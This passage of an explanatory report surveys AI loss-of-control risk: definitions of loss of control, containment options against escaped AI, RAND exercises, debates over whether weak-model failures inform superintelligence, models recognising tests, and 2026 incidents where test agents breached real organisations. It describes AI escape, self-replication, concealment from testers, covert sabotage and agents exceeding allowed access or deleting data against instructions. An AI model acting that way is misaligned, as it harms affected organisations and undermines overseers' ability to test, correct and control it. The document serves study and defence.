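Davidson also objects that somebody would stay in power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would own the companies and receive the profits, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

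Ownership may protect people less than Davidson expects. Kulveit and his co-authors cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also people, so the example doesn't show that everyone could lose power to machines. If Davidson is right, a few people could still reverse course, but everyone else would have to persuade them without being able to threaten a strike.

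## Can an AI system already out of control be contained?

If an AI system escapes its operators' control, they may have only days to respond, while a country that loses power slowly may have years to change course. The operators' options depend on how far the system has spread, what anyone prepared beforehand, and what kind of incident it is. People use "loss of control" for anything from an AI assistant ignoring an instruction to the end of humanity.

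### Three degrees

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report has a stricter definition, which requires AI systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A coding assistant recently deleted a company's entire database even though its user had told it to change nothing. This arguably meets the European definition, but it doesn't meet the report's because regaining control was simple.

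Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models can deceive their testers, compares these definitions in a report by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* proposes three degrees of loss of control, which differ in severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to stop. The deleted database is an example. Another is an AI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest offer.
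- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can contain it, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

Stix and colleagues think only the second and third should be called "loss of control". Persistence, as they use the word, depends on whether people can both stop the AI system from doing more harm and stop whatever it has already set going. If a system had helped to release a new virus, switching the system off would prevent it from doing more harm but would not stop the epidemic.

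A review of what researchers mean by loss of control covered 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments. It found 40 scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to plot on a graph. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The other eight fell in the bounded range and included two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a large war.

A scenario counted as concrete if they could put a price on its outcome. They found published estimates for half of the 12 and made rough calculations for the rest. They then converted dollars to a scale from 0 to 100, on which 0 stands for $1 and 100 for $550 trillion:

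score = 100 × log(cost) / log($550 trillion)

An event that costs ten times as much scores about 7 points higher on this scale. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, or 62 points. That figure is adapted from a threshold the US government used in 2011 to identify national-level events. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios cost $30 billion, or 71 points.

The graph has two axes, but the same estimate supplied both severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on the diagonal. The graph therefore could not correctly place an event that was terrible but brief, or one that had done little damage so far but was impossible to stop. The second kind is more worrying. An AI system that had quietly spread to thousands of computers and done nothing yet would score low until it acted. Stix and colleagues say that cost may not be the perfect measure, and they ask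 for research on cases where severity and persistence differ.

They also leave out human disempowerment because its outcome is so uncertain. This is a large omission, since permanent disempowerment is one of the two outcomes that would end adaptation. A price might not reflect it at all, because people living comfortably under AI rulers forever could have an excellent economy. The 12 scenarios are also ones that writers chose to describe in detail, so they are little evidence of what is likely. Extinction may be over-represented among them because it is easy to price.

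### Where a response can still work

A deviation hardly needs an emergency response, and by definition no response works against strict loss of control. Emergency response therefore matters for the cases in between, and its most important task is to keep them from becoming strict loss of control. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of the computers behind critical services, which drastically slows hospitals and ports. People take the computers offline, but the system resists removal and recovery is slow. The four conditions for adaptation still hold, because people are alive, know what is happening, and have the power and the time to act.

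The three degrees describe how an event ends, which the administrators in the scenario can't yet know. They know that they are locked out, but not whether they are in the middle of a bounded event or at the start of a strict one. Stix and colleagues accept that an event can cascade from one degree to the next, and add that people may lose control so gradually that nobody can say when it happened.

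They call the dangerous period before any loss of control a "state of vulnerability". A society is in this state once some AI system has, or could acquire, enough ability, resources and access to cause a bounded or strict loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They compare it to sitting on a powder keg, which could be set off by misalignment, meaning the system's goals differ from those its makers intended, or by an ordinary malfunction of the kind any complicated software can have.

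People could bring about a state of vulnerability by giving a capable system access to a power grid or an army because it does the job well. A system might also acquire that access on its own. To postpone this, Stix and colleagues recommend examining where a system will be used, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do there before deploying it. An AI assistant that sorts a doctor's mail needs to read messages, but perhaps not to send them, and it doesn't need access to the pharmacy's ordering system. Such limits are a form of advance adaptation.

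Stix and colleagues expect the limits to erode, because more access makes a system more useful and competitors will grant it. After that, they argue, either nothing ever goes wrong, which nobody could prove in advance, or loss of control is only "suspended". Safeguards may be holding it off, or the trigger may not have come yet, and people may not know which. Each time someone gives a system new abilities or access, society again risks losing control.

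This is a good argument for being prepared, but it gives weaker support to Stix and colleagues' further claim that loss of control is eventually highly likely, because a risk above zero may never come true. If the chance of a serious malfunction were 1% a year, a system in service for 30 years would have a 26% chance of one. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the yearly chance, and nobody else can say with confidence what it would be. Their argument also covers both bounded and strict events, so the loss of control that eventually came might be one that people could contain if they were ready.

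### How ready governments are

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports limited readiness for such incidents, with gaps at each stage of a response.

Containment starts with detection, but experts don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape control or on the best warning signs. Detection relies mostly on tests that developers run themselves, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. If developers publish a model for anyone to download, people can alter it and run it where nobody is monitoring it.

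The second stage is escalation, in which somebody decides that a problem has become an emergency. Companies have no consistent approach to this in their safety frameworks, and there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. An engineer who notices something odd may not know whom to call or whether it is serious enough to report. Somani and colleagues recommend agreed procedures, regular drills, mandatory reporting and protection for employees who speak up.

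Firewalls and programs that detect malicious software are essential for containing an AI system that is already out of control. But Somani and colleagues think these defenses may not be enough, and that containment may fail altogether if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

A hypothetical example shows how much the delay could matter. Suppose an AI system escapes with 10 copies of itself, and the number of copies doubles every 12 hours. People have a tool with a 99.9% chance of finding and deleting any given copy, independent of whether it finds the others.

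| Time until people act | Copies | Copies the tool would miss, on average | Chance of deleting every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 3 days | 640 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 7 days | 163,840 | 164 | practically none |

After a week, the tool still deletes 99.9% of the copies, but if the remaining 164 keep doubling, there will be about as many copies as before within five days. Real copies would probably spread more slowly, because a large model needs expensive chips that only some computers have, and people could search those computers first. But the tool might also do worse than in this example, because a copy that had learned to hide could share the method with the others.

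### Four rehearsals in Washington's chairs

RAND also ran the same two-hour exercise four times from spring 2025, with different participants each time (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. They played the members of the committee of top officials that advises the president on national security.

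In the first half, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar reports are coming in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

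In all four runs, the players' decisions depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese moves, for example against Taiwan. If AI agents had launched it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They could hardly threaten China and seek its help at the same time. A government that guessed wrong in the first week might lose time and threaten the country whose cooperation it would need in the second.

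The players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down some of them without shutting down all.

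Once the players knew about the AI agents, many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible, because the agents had already spread so far. They listed what they wished they had:

- experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, probably borrowed from AI companies
- a means of communication that the agents had not compromised
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
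- a private channel to the Chinese government for this kind of emergency
- a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down.

They disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to help by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

The pessimism about the second half needs some discounting. RAND's designers had decided that the agents would be everywhere within a week, so the exercise couldn't test whether people would have stopped them earlier. The players also had only two hours, and they gave opinions, not measurements. The wish list is more informative. Almost everything on it has to exist before the attack. For example, nobody can set up a trusted telephone line to Beijing over a network that hostile AI agents may control.

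### Last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three drastic steps a government might take against an AI system that had already spread around the world. He chose them because they might work worldwide and because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice. He assumed an extreme case, in which the AI system threatens people on a large scale and can keep running without human maintenance.

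The most violent option would be to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics and power lines on the ground. One explosion would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching even a tenth of the world's land would take around 150. Vermeer sets out four conditions for this to make sense. The pulses would have to do enough damage to the right equipment, which nobody can know without trying. There would have to be enough suitable weapons. Other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate, although the operation would look exactly like a first strike. Finally, the operation would have to harm the AI system more than it harmed people.

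That last condition is hard for any drastic measure to meet. A hospital needs electricity within hours, while an AI system with backups and protected machines might be able to wait. People would also lose the computers and communications they needed to finish containing the system. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, and notes that if people knew where the system was running, it would be better to cut the power there.

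Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though still very harmful, because banks, emergency services and power companies depend on it. It would be meant to stop the AI system from copying itself further and to keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer looks at disrupting the systems that direct traffic, disrupting the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting major hubs and undersea cables. Engineers built the internet to survive damage, and much of it lies outside American control, so none of these methods would shut it down completely. The directory might be the easiest to shut down, but it exists mainly for people's convenience, and a capable AI system might not need it.

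Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to find and remove every copy worldwide, and organise that effort without the internet.

The third option is to fight AI with AI. Vermeer considers narrow programs that would spread from computer to computer and have little or no ability to set their own goals. Some, which he calls "digital vermin", would use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Others would find and delete copies of the system. This approach would be more selective than a nuclear pulse, but such programs are speculative, might not beat a sophisticated opponent, and might get out of control themselves.

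| Option | What it might achieve | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Destroy or disable equipment the AI system needs | Ruined power grids, nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | Slow the system's spread and coordination | Loss of essential services and communications |
| Specialised AI | Deny the system computing power, or delete it | A second system out of control |

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has spread worldwide. He argues that countries should plan together before a crisis and that preventing the situation is most important. His conclusion applies to the late stage of a very bad case. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre, and non-technical ones, such as deterring or persuading the system. These measures would be most likely to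 work in the first days, when the system has few copies and people know where most of them are.

### Hardening the world in advance

Since a late response looks so unpromising, it might be better to build a world in which an escaped system can do less. The older idea was to prevent escape by keeping the system in a sealed environment. More than a decade ago, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this in a series of conversations in which he played a superintelligent AI system trying to get out and another person played the gatekeeper who had to refuse. Some gatekeepers held firm, but Yudkowsky often persuaded them to let him out, and many people in the field concluded that containment was hopeless.

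Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, propose containing the system where it tries to do harm. Their hypothesis is that infrastructure could be protected with safeguards based on the limits of computation, information and physics, which would bind even a far superior intelligence. They don't expect perfect containment, but think such safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" hostile actions and so give people time to respond.

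A one-time pad is an example of a defense that greater intelligence can't defeat. It is a cipher whose key is completely random, as long as the message, and never used again. An enemy who intercepts five scrambled letters can't tell whether they mean "fight" or "truce", because for each word there is exactly one key that would produce those letters, and all keys are equally likely. But the cipher protects a message only while the people who hold the key keep it secret, and much of what a society has to protect isn't a message. A water pump, for example, has to accept commands from someone, so there is always a way to control it.

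This makes people an obvious weak point. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the system that tries it, and that a safeguard can require several people to agree. If an AI system has a 10% chance of persuading any one official, and it has to persuade three who decide independently, its chance of success is 0.1%. But officials who share an office, a boss and a set of opinions are more likely to be persuaded by the same argument. If an argument that works on the first official works on each of the others half the time, the system's chance rises to 2.5%.

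The commentary *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* accepts that this is the stronger part of the proposal but doubts the rest. It objects that people have already got past many of the safeguards RAND recommends, so there is little reason to expect those safeguards to stop a superintelligence. Security also takes years to review and improve, and AI might advance much faster. An AI system might not need to defeat everybody if it could kill 1% of the world's population and frighten the rest into obedience. To rule that out, governments would have to secure weapons, food, water, power stations and vehicles everywhere, at a time when many of them don't believe in the danger.

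The first objection is partly unfair. A lock that some burglars can pick still keeps most out and slows the rest, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that safeguards buy time. The point about scale is harder to answer. If a system attacks 200 facilities and each has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 13%. Hardening would then be worthwhile mainly if people can endure the loss of a few facilities, that is, if the event stays bounded.

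The commentary also credits hardening with an advantage over most safety research, which is that a well-protected water supply is protected against every AI system, including one run by a careless or malicious person. Making one company's system trustworthy does nothing about systems that other people run. But hardening would do little if a superintelligence invented a wholly new kind of weapon, as physicists once invented the atomic bomb.

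### When the layers fail together

No single measure here looks reliable, so Stix and colleagues recommend defence in depth, several layers of protection that back each other up. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's formula for extinction gives an example with three layers: prevention, response and resilience. "Resilience" here means only the last layer, not a society's general capacity to adapt.

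In an example with invented numbers, prevention fails 10% of the time. Response fails in 20% of those cases, and resilience fails in 10% of the cases where both have failed. All three therefore fail in 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 of cases, or 0.2%, so together they stop 998 out of 1,000 catastrophes even though each layer fails fairly often.

This is a reasonable way to think about an asteroid, because failing to detect one doesn't make the famine it causes any worse. But an AI system that has defeated the response has shown that it is capable, and the same abilities may help it defeat the last layer, resilience. If a system able to defeat the response also defeats resilience 90% of the time, the chance that everything fails is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018, or 1.8%. The risk is nine times as high as before, even though prevention and response work just as well. Failures of prevention and response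 can also depend on each other, as the last row of the table assumes.

| Assumption | Prevention fails | Response then fails | Resilience then fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure makes the next no likelier | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Beating the response shows an opponent that usually beats resilience | 10% | 20% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Beating prevention also makes it likelier to beat the response | 10% | 60% | 90% | 5.4% |

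In the last row, the two later layers together save people in fewer than half of the cases that reach them. If prevention failed half as often, the risk would halve in every row. More food stores and shelters might halve the risk in the first row but have almost no effect in the others, where the opponent could target the stores and shelters.

Some failures of response would have ordinary causes, such as an official being on holiday or an argument over who was in charge, and would not be evidence of the AI system's strength. If half of the failures in the second row were of this kind, and resilience failed only 10% of the time after them, the total would fall from 1.8% to 1%. People can also choose layers that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A program that watches for suspicious behaviour may share a blind spot with a second program built on the same AI model. A water plant whose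 staff can disconnect the computers and turn the valves by hand has its own weaknesses, but an AI system that had fooled both programs would still have to deal with the staff.

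## Can failures of weaker AI systems prepare us for stronger ones?

Developers can test safeguards only on AI systems that exist, and so far those have been too weak to take over the world. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this is the central difficulty in building superintelligence, AI better than people at almost every mental task. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded.

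### One try

Alignment means getting an AI system to have the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the period before AI can kill everyone or resist correction from the period after. Engineers can test their alignment methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, compares this to landing a probe on Mars in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers can't fully rehearse a Mars landing either, but a space agency that crashes a probe can build another. Adler points out that Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment if they had enough retries. They are applying Bostrom's worry about trial and error to alignment.

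People sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as Apollo 11 did in landing on the Moon. So the argument also needs the claim that earlier tests are a poor guide to how an AI will behave once a failure could be permanent. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, supports this with an analogy. You want to know whether your colleague Bob would make a safe dictator, so you first make him pretend dictator of a small town. He behaves well, but he knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you learn little about what he would do with an army.

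Giving someone more power slowly might not prevent a coup. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI imagines someone who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. For years the general has a good reason to be loyal, because he would lose if he rebelled. One day that reason disappears, even though his army is only one soldier larger than the day before.

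Researchers could try to get around this by deceiving a weaker AI system into thinking it could take over, and training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the method would then have worked only on a system that people could fool. Researchers could also try to read a system's thoughts and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but they would need a theory of how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and they couldn't test that theory in advance either. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries, with only a few small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, but anyone who had relied on it to send a parcel at close to the speed of light would have failed.

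Newton's theory was imperfect, but it was still good enough to get people to the Moon. How well lessons from weaker AI systems apply to a superintelligence depends on how far it would be beyond the tested range, and nobody knows that.

Adler also considers detecting that alignment has failed and switching the system off before it escapes. One reply is that the detector and the switch would then have to work the first time. He is torn about this reply, and it seems too simple. Engineers can test whether a switch cuts the power to a data centre, and the result doesn't depend on which AI is running there, but they can't test whether a superintelligence would let anyone reach the switch. So some parts of a safeguard carry over from weak systems to strong ones better than others.

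### Warnings and lessons

Even if weaker systems fail in alarming ways first, people may not learn what they need to know. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, also from the supplement, describes how OceanGate took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. When critics said the hull might fail, the company answered that its sensors would give a warning. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. After a few more dives without trouble, the hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone on board.

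Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning is useless without a theory for interpreting it. But in 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations told management that repeated dives could damage the hull, and that monitoring wouldn't help if it failed within milliseconds. The company fired him. He knew enough to say that nobody should dive, although he couldn't have said which monitor reading meant danger. People might similarly know enough to stop building stronger AI systems long before they know how to build them safely.

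To keep building safely after a failure, AI companies would need to find its cause. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable fault in the wiring, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts this with how AI companies respond when a model misbehaves, which is to retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. For example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese.

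In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the failures of weak AI systems will look like small versions of a takeover. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. The disasters that people survive will probably involve less capable systems, and people may draw the wrong lesson from them. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might call for a more capable AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance that Covid-19 came from a laboratory should have been enough to ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, but no worldwide ban followed.

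### Collier and her critics

In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review in *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argues that the book assumes a sudden jump in AI ability without defending that assumption. She thinks people will have more than one chance if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, because today's systems would resemble later ones closely enough for researchers to learn something useful from them. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there.

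In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms (2025) replies that continuous progress can be fast, and that even slow progress wouldn't provide a second chance. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers have plenty of useful experience with spacecraft, but if they fail to deflect the asteroid, everyone dies. Harms accepts that a long period with weaker AI would help researchers improve, but a weaker system that tries to take over and fails gives them no experience of one strong enough to succeed.

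Collier answered in the comments that this assumes what it needs to prove, because some superintelligences might not be able to take over the world. Whether one could depends on the world it is in as well as on its own abilities. A takeover might require making new biological agents, for example, and biologists have told her that this would take many slow experiments, however clever the designer. She expects a huge range of ability in which AI is better than human experts but can't defeat humanity by itself. The outcome in that range would depend on how people respond, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

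This is Collier's best point, because it connects the first-try argument with advance adaptation. If people secure laboratories and power stations while AI systems are in that range, a system needs to be more capable to take over, and people get more time to study weaker ones. But people could also become complacent, and a system that fails to take over this year might succeed next year against the same defences.

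The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Collier agrees that there is an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die, and Harms and Bensinger say that research on today's systems is relevant but insufficient. An example with invented numbers shows how they could both be right. Suppose that a safeguard has 20 flaws, and that each has an independent 30% chance of causing a catastrophe when people first use the safeguard on a superintelligence. If engineers have fixed none of them, the chance of success is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. If weaker systems have revealed 18 flaws and engineers have fixed them, the chance is 0.7², or 49%. Fixing those flaws makes success about 600 times as likely but still leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe. If weaker systems reveal only 10 flaws and engineers fix those, the chance of success is about 3%.

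In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks there will be many opportunities to reduce the risk before superintelligence arrives. He expects that by then researchers will have worked with much more powerful systems than today's and will be used to seeing them do harmful things that nobody intended. He agrees that superintelligence built with current techniques in a world like today's would probably be fatal, but objects that the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, barely considers whether a different world would change the outcome. One reader of *The Problem*, which also presents MIRI's case, guessed that three years with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover a third as likely.

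The philosopher Will MacAskill also reviewed the book critically. He puts the risk of a takeover between 1% and 40%, and favours doing many things that each help a little, including slowing AI development at the critical stage. Replying to Bensinger, he asks how anyone can be so sure that this wouldn't be enough, especially if nearly human-level AI helped with the research. Bensinger expects little from such help, because an AI system might be as stumped as people are, be confidently wrong, or see that helping isn't in its interest. He suspects that a system too limited to notice that its goals differ from ours would also be too limited to solve alignment. That might not hold for all systems, since a program that only checks proofs could help with the mathematics without having goals of its own.

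Good behaviour may also carry over. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that systems trained to follow instructions when they have few options may continue to do so when they have many. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which shaped people to have children but didn't stop them from inventing contraception. One reply is that people still want children. This is somewhat reassuring, but a system that kept most of its intended goals could still cause a disaster if it lost one that mattered.

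Several kinds of evidence could shift this disagreement.

| What researchers could do | Result that would support Collier | Result that would support Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Use a safeguard, unchanged, on each stronger model | It fails no more often than before | It fails in new ways each time |
| Predict how the next model will misbehave | Most predictions come true | Most failures come as a surprise |
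| Have AI design a difficult biological product | It needs many slow experiments | The design works almost at once |

The first test is probably the most useful, provided that nobody adjusts the safeguard between models. Companies usually do adjust it, so success with their latest model is weak evidence that the old method carried over. Even ten successes in a row would come from systems that couldn't take over. Repeated failure would therefore be stronger evidence against Collier than repeated success would be against Yudkowsky and Soares.

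### What people lose by forbidding error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against forbidding experiments until someone has shown that they are safe, a rule that can seem appealing if the first serious error could be the last. He called this approach "trial without error". People discover many dangers, and many ways to avoid them, only by trying things, so a society that permits no errors also stops learning. It also gives up whatever safety the new technology would have brought. For example, a country that refuses a vaccine until nobody can imagine a side effect leaves its people exposed to the disease. Wildavsky preferred many small trials by different people, because the errors would be small too.

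Wildavsky discusses an earlier argument by the philosopher Robert Goodin, from the debate about nuclear power, that trial and error is appropriate only if the errors are likely to be small and people can recognise and correct them. A mistake by a customer-service chatbot usually meets these conditions, but a takeover does not. Wildavsky's approach therefore supports experiments with weak systems but gives no reason to risk an error that would end all experiments.

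We can't plan to experiment right up to the point of danger and stop there, because nobody knows where that point is. Adler notes that nuclear engineers know exactly how fast neutrons have to multiply for a reaction to run out of control, while AI researchers have no such number. If people stopped early enough to leave a large margin for error, they would give up some of the benefits and some of the learning that Wildavsky had in mind. They would lose less if a ban left useful, narrower systems alone. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want an exception for medical AI, as long as it has adequate oversight and avoids dangerous generality.

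Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more recent case for learning as we go. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish what an AI system can do from how much power people give it. Before a bank or hospital trusts a system with important decisions, it will want the system to do well at less important ones, where a serious flaw will usually show up. They therefore recommend resilience, including better defences and incident reporting. They are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few developers because this would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone depending on those few.

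But the disloyal general also got his army by being promoted for a good record. An AI system that was waiting for an opportunity would do its minor jobs well and receive more important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem for developers to deal with before and after release. That may be right, but then avoiding catastrophe depends on solving that problem, and slow adoption doesn't solve it. Adoption also isn't slow everywhere. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system, while the company that built it uses it immediately to write software and do research. Bensinger remarks that people spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from a sealed computer, and that companies then rushed to connect their strongest systems to the internet.

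Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations are good even if their view of superintelligence is wrong. Better incident reports would help with systems in the range of abilities that Collier describes, but they can't show that a system with a good record is safe.

### What a clean record can show

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the highest plausible failure rate of a system that has passed every test. If the system fails each test independently with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*.

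After 300 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A 1% limit may be good enough for a program that sorts mail. To lower that limit to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

The rule assumes that the next case resembles the tests. If engineers test 300 parachutes in calm air, they learn little about how the next one will open in a storm. An AI system might also notice the difference between the tests and the real case, and behave differently because of it. Passing 300 tests therefore wouldn't distinguish a reliable system from one that behaves well only until misbehaving could succeed.

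Suppose there is a 10% chance before testing that a system is waiting for an opportunity in this way, and a 90% chance that it is sound and never fails. The value of the tests depends on how often a waiting system would mistake a test for a real opportunity and reveal itself.

| Chance that any one test fools a waiting system | Chance that a waiting system passes all 300 | Chance that the system is waiting, given that it passed |
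|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.5% |

The testers learn nothing from 300 successes in the first row, but in the last row the same number lowers their estimate of the risk by a factor of almost 20. Running more tests helps only if some of them are convincing. The table also assumes that each test has an independent chance of fooling the system. If all the tests share a giveaway, such as a fictional company that never has any customers, a system that has spotted it once can spot it every time.

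### How often models recognise a test

Current models can often tell when someone is testing them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from standard tests and others from real use. They asked models to estimate the probability that each came from a test, then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts in which an AI agent carried out a task than on ordinary chats.

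That experiment asked the models directly whether they were being tested, but models sometimes bring this up unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report released with the model, reports that the model did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated test of its behaviour. In one, it wrote, "I think you're testing me." It could have suspected a test more often without writing it down. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this suspicion, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

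*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The researchers trained models not to act covertly, for example by lying or secretly sabotaging a task. In OpenAI's o3, covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, but the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning to make them more aware of being tested, covert actions became rarer. Making the models less aware had the opposite effect. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, and the 0.4% may understate how often the trained o3 would act covertly in real use.

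By early 2026, this had begun to limit what testers could learn. Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February and saw no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model frequently said that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

None of this shows that these models are waiting for an opportunity. A model may behave better in a test because it has learned what testers like to see. Detecting a test is also easier than being sure that a situation is real. A system that suspects tests everywhere might mistake a real opportunity for a trap and pass it up, which could protect people for a while. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a system that had built its own weapon or escape route would understand it in detail and have much less reason to suspect a trap.

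## Did the AI incidents of 2026 lead to lasting changes?

Several times in 2026, AI models that companies were testing got into the computer systems of real organisations. People could still stop the models each time, and nobody lost power to them. But a more capable system behaving the same way might have done far more harm, so the incidents were near-misses. They are an early test of whether people change what they do after a small AI failure.

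### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It had switched off some safeguards but meant to keep the models off the internet. Agents, copies of a model that can act on a computer by themselves, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

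OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had breached three organisations. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The first search missed a fourth incident, so Anthropic widened it to about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. OpenAI also searched its own records and found that a model had accessed non-public statistics of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.

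| Incident | Occurred | Discovered by the company | Disclosed | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | September | Wider search after the discovery |
| Three other Claude models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July | To the organisations from 27 July, to the public on 30 July | Tests stopped on 23 July |
| OpenAI model accesses Medicare statistics | 18 June | August | To the government on 10 September, to the public in late September | New notification rules announced by 6 October |
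| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | To Hugging Face on 20 July, to the public on 21 July | Tests stopped from 19 July |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | Training paused on 20 September |

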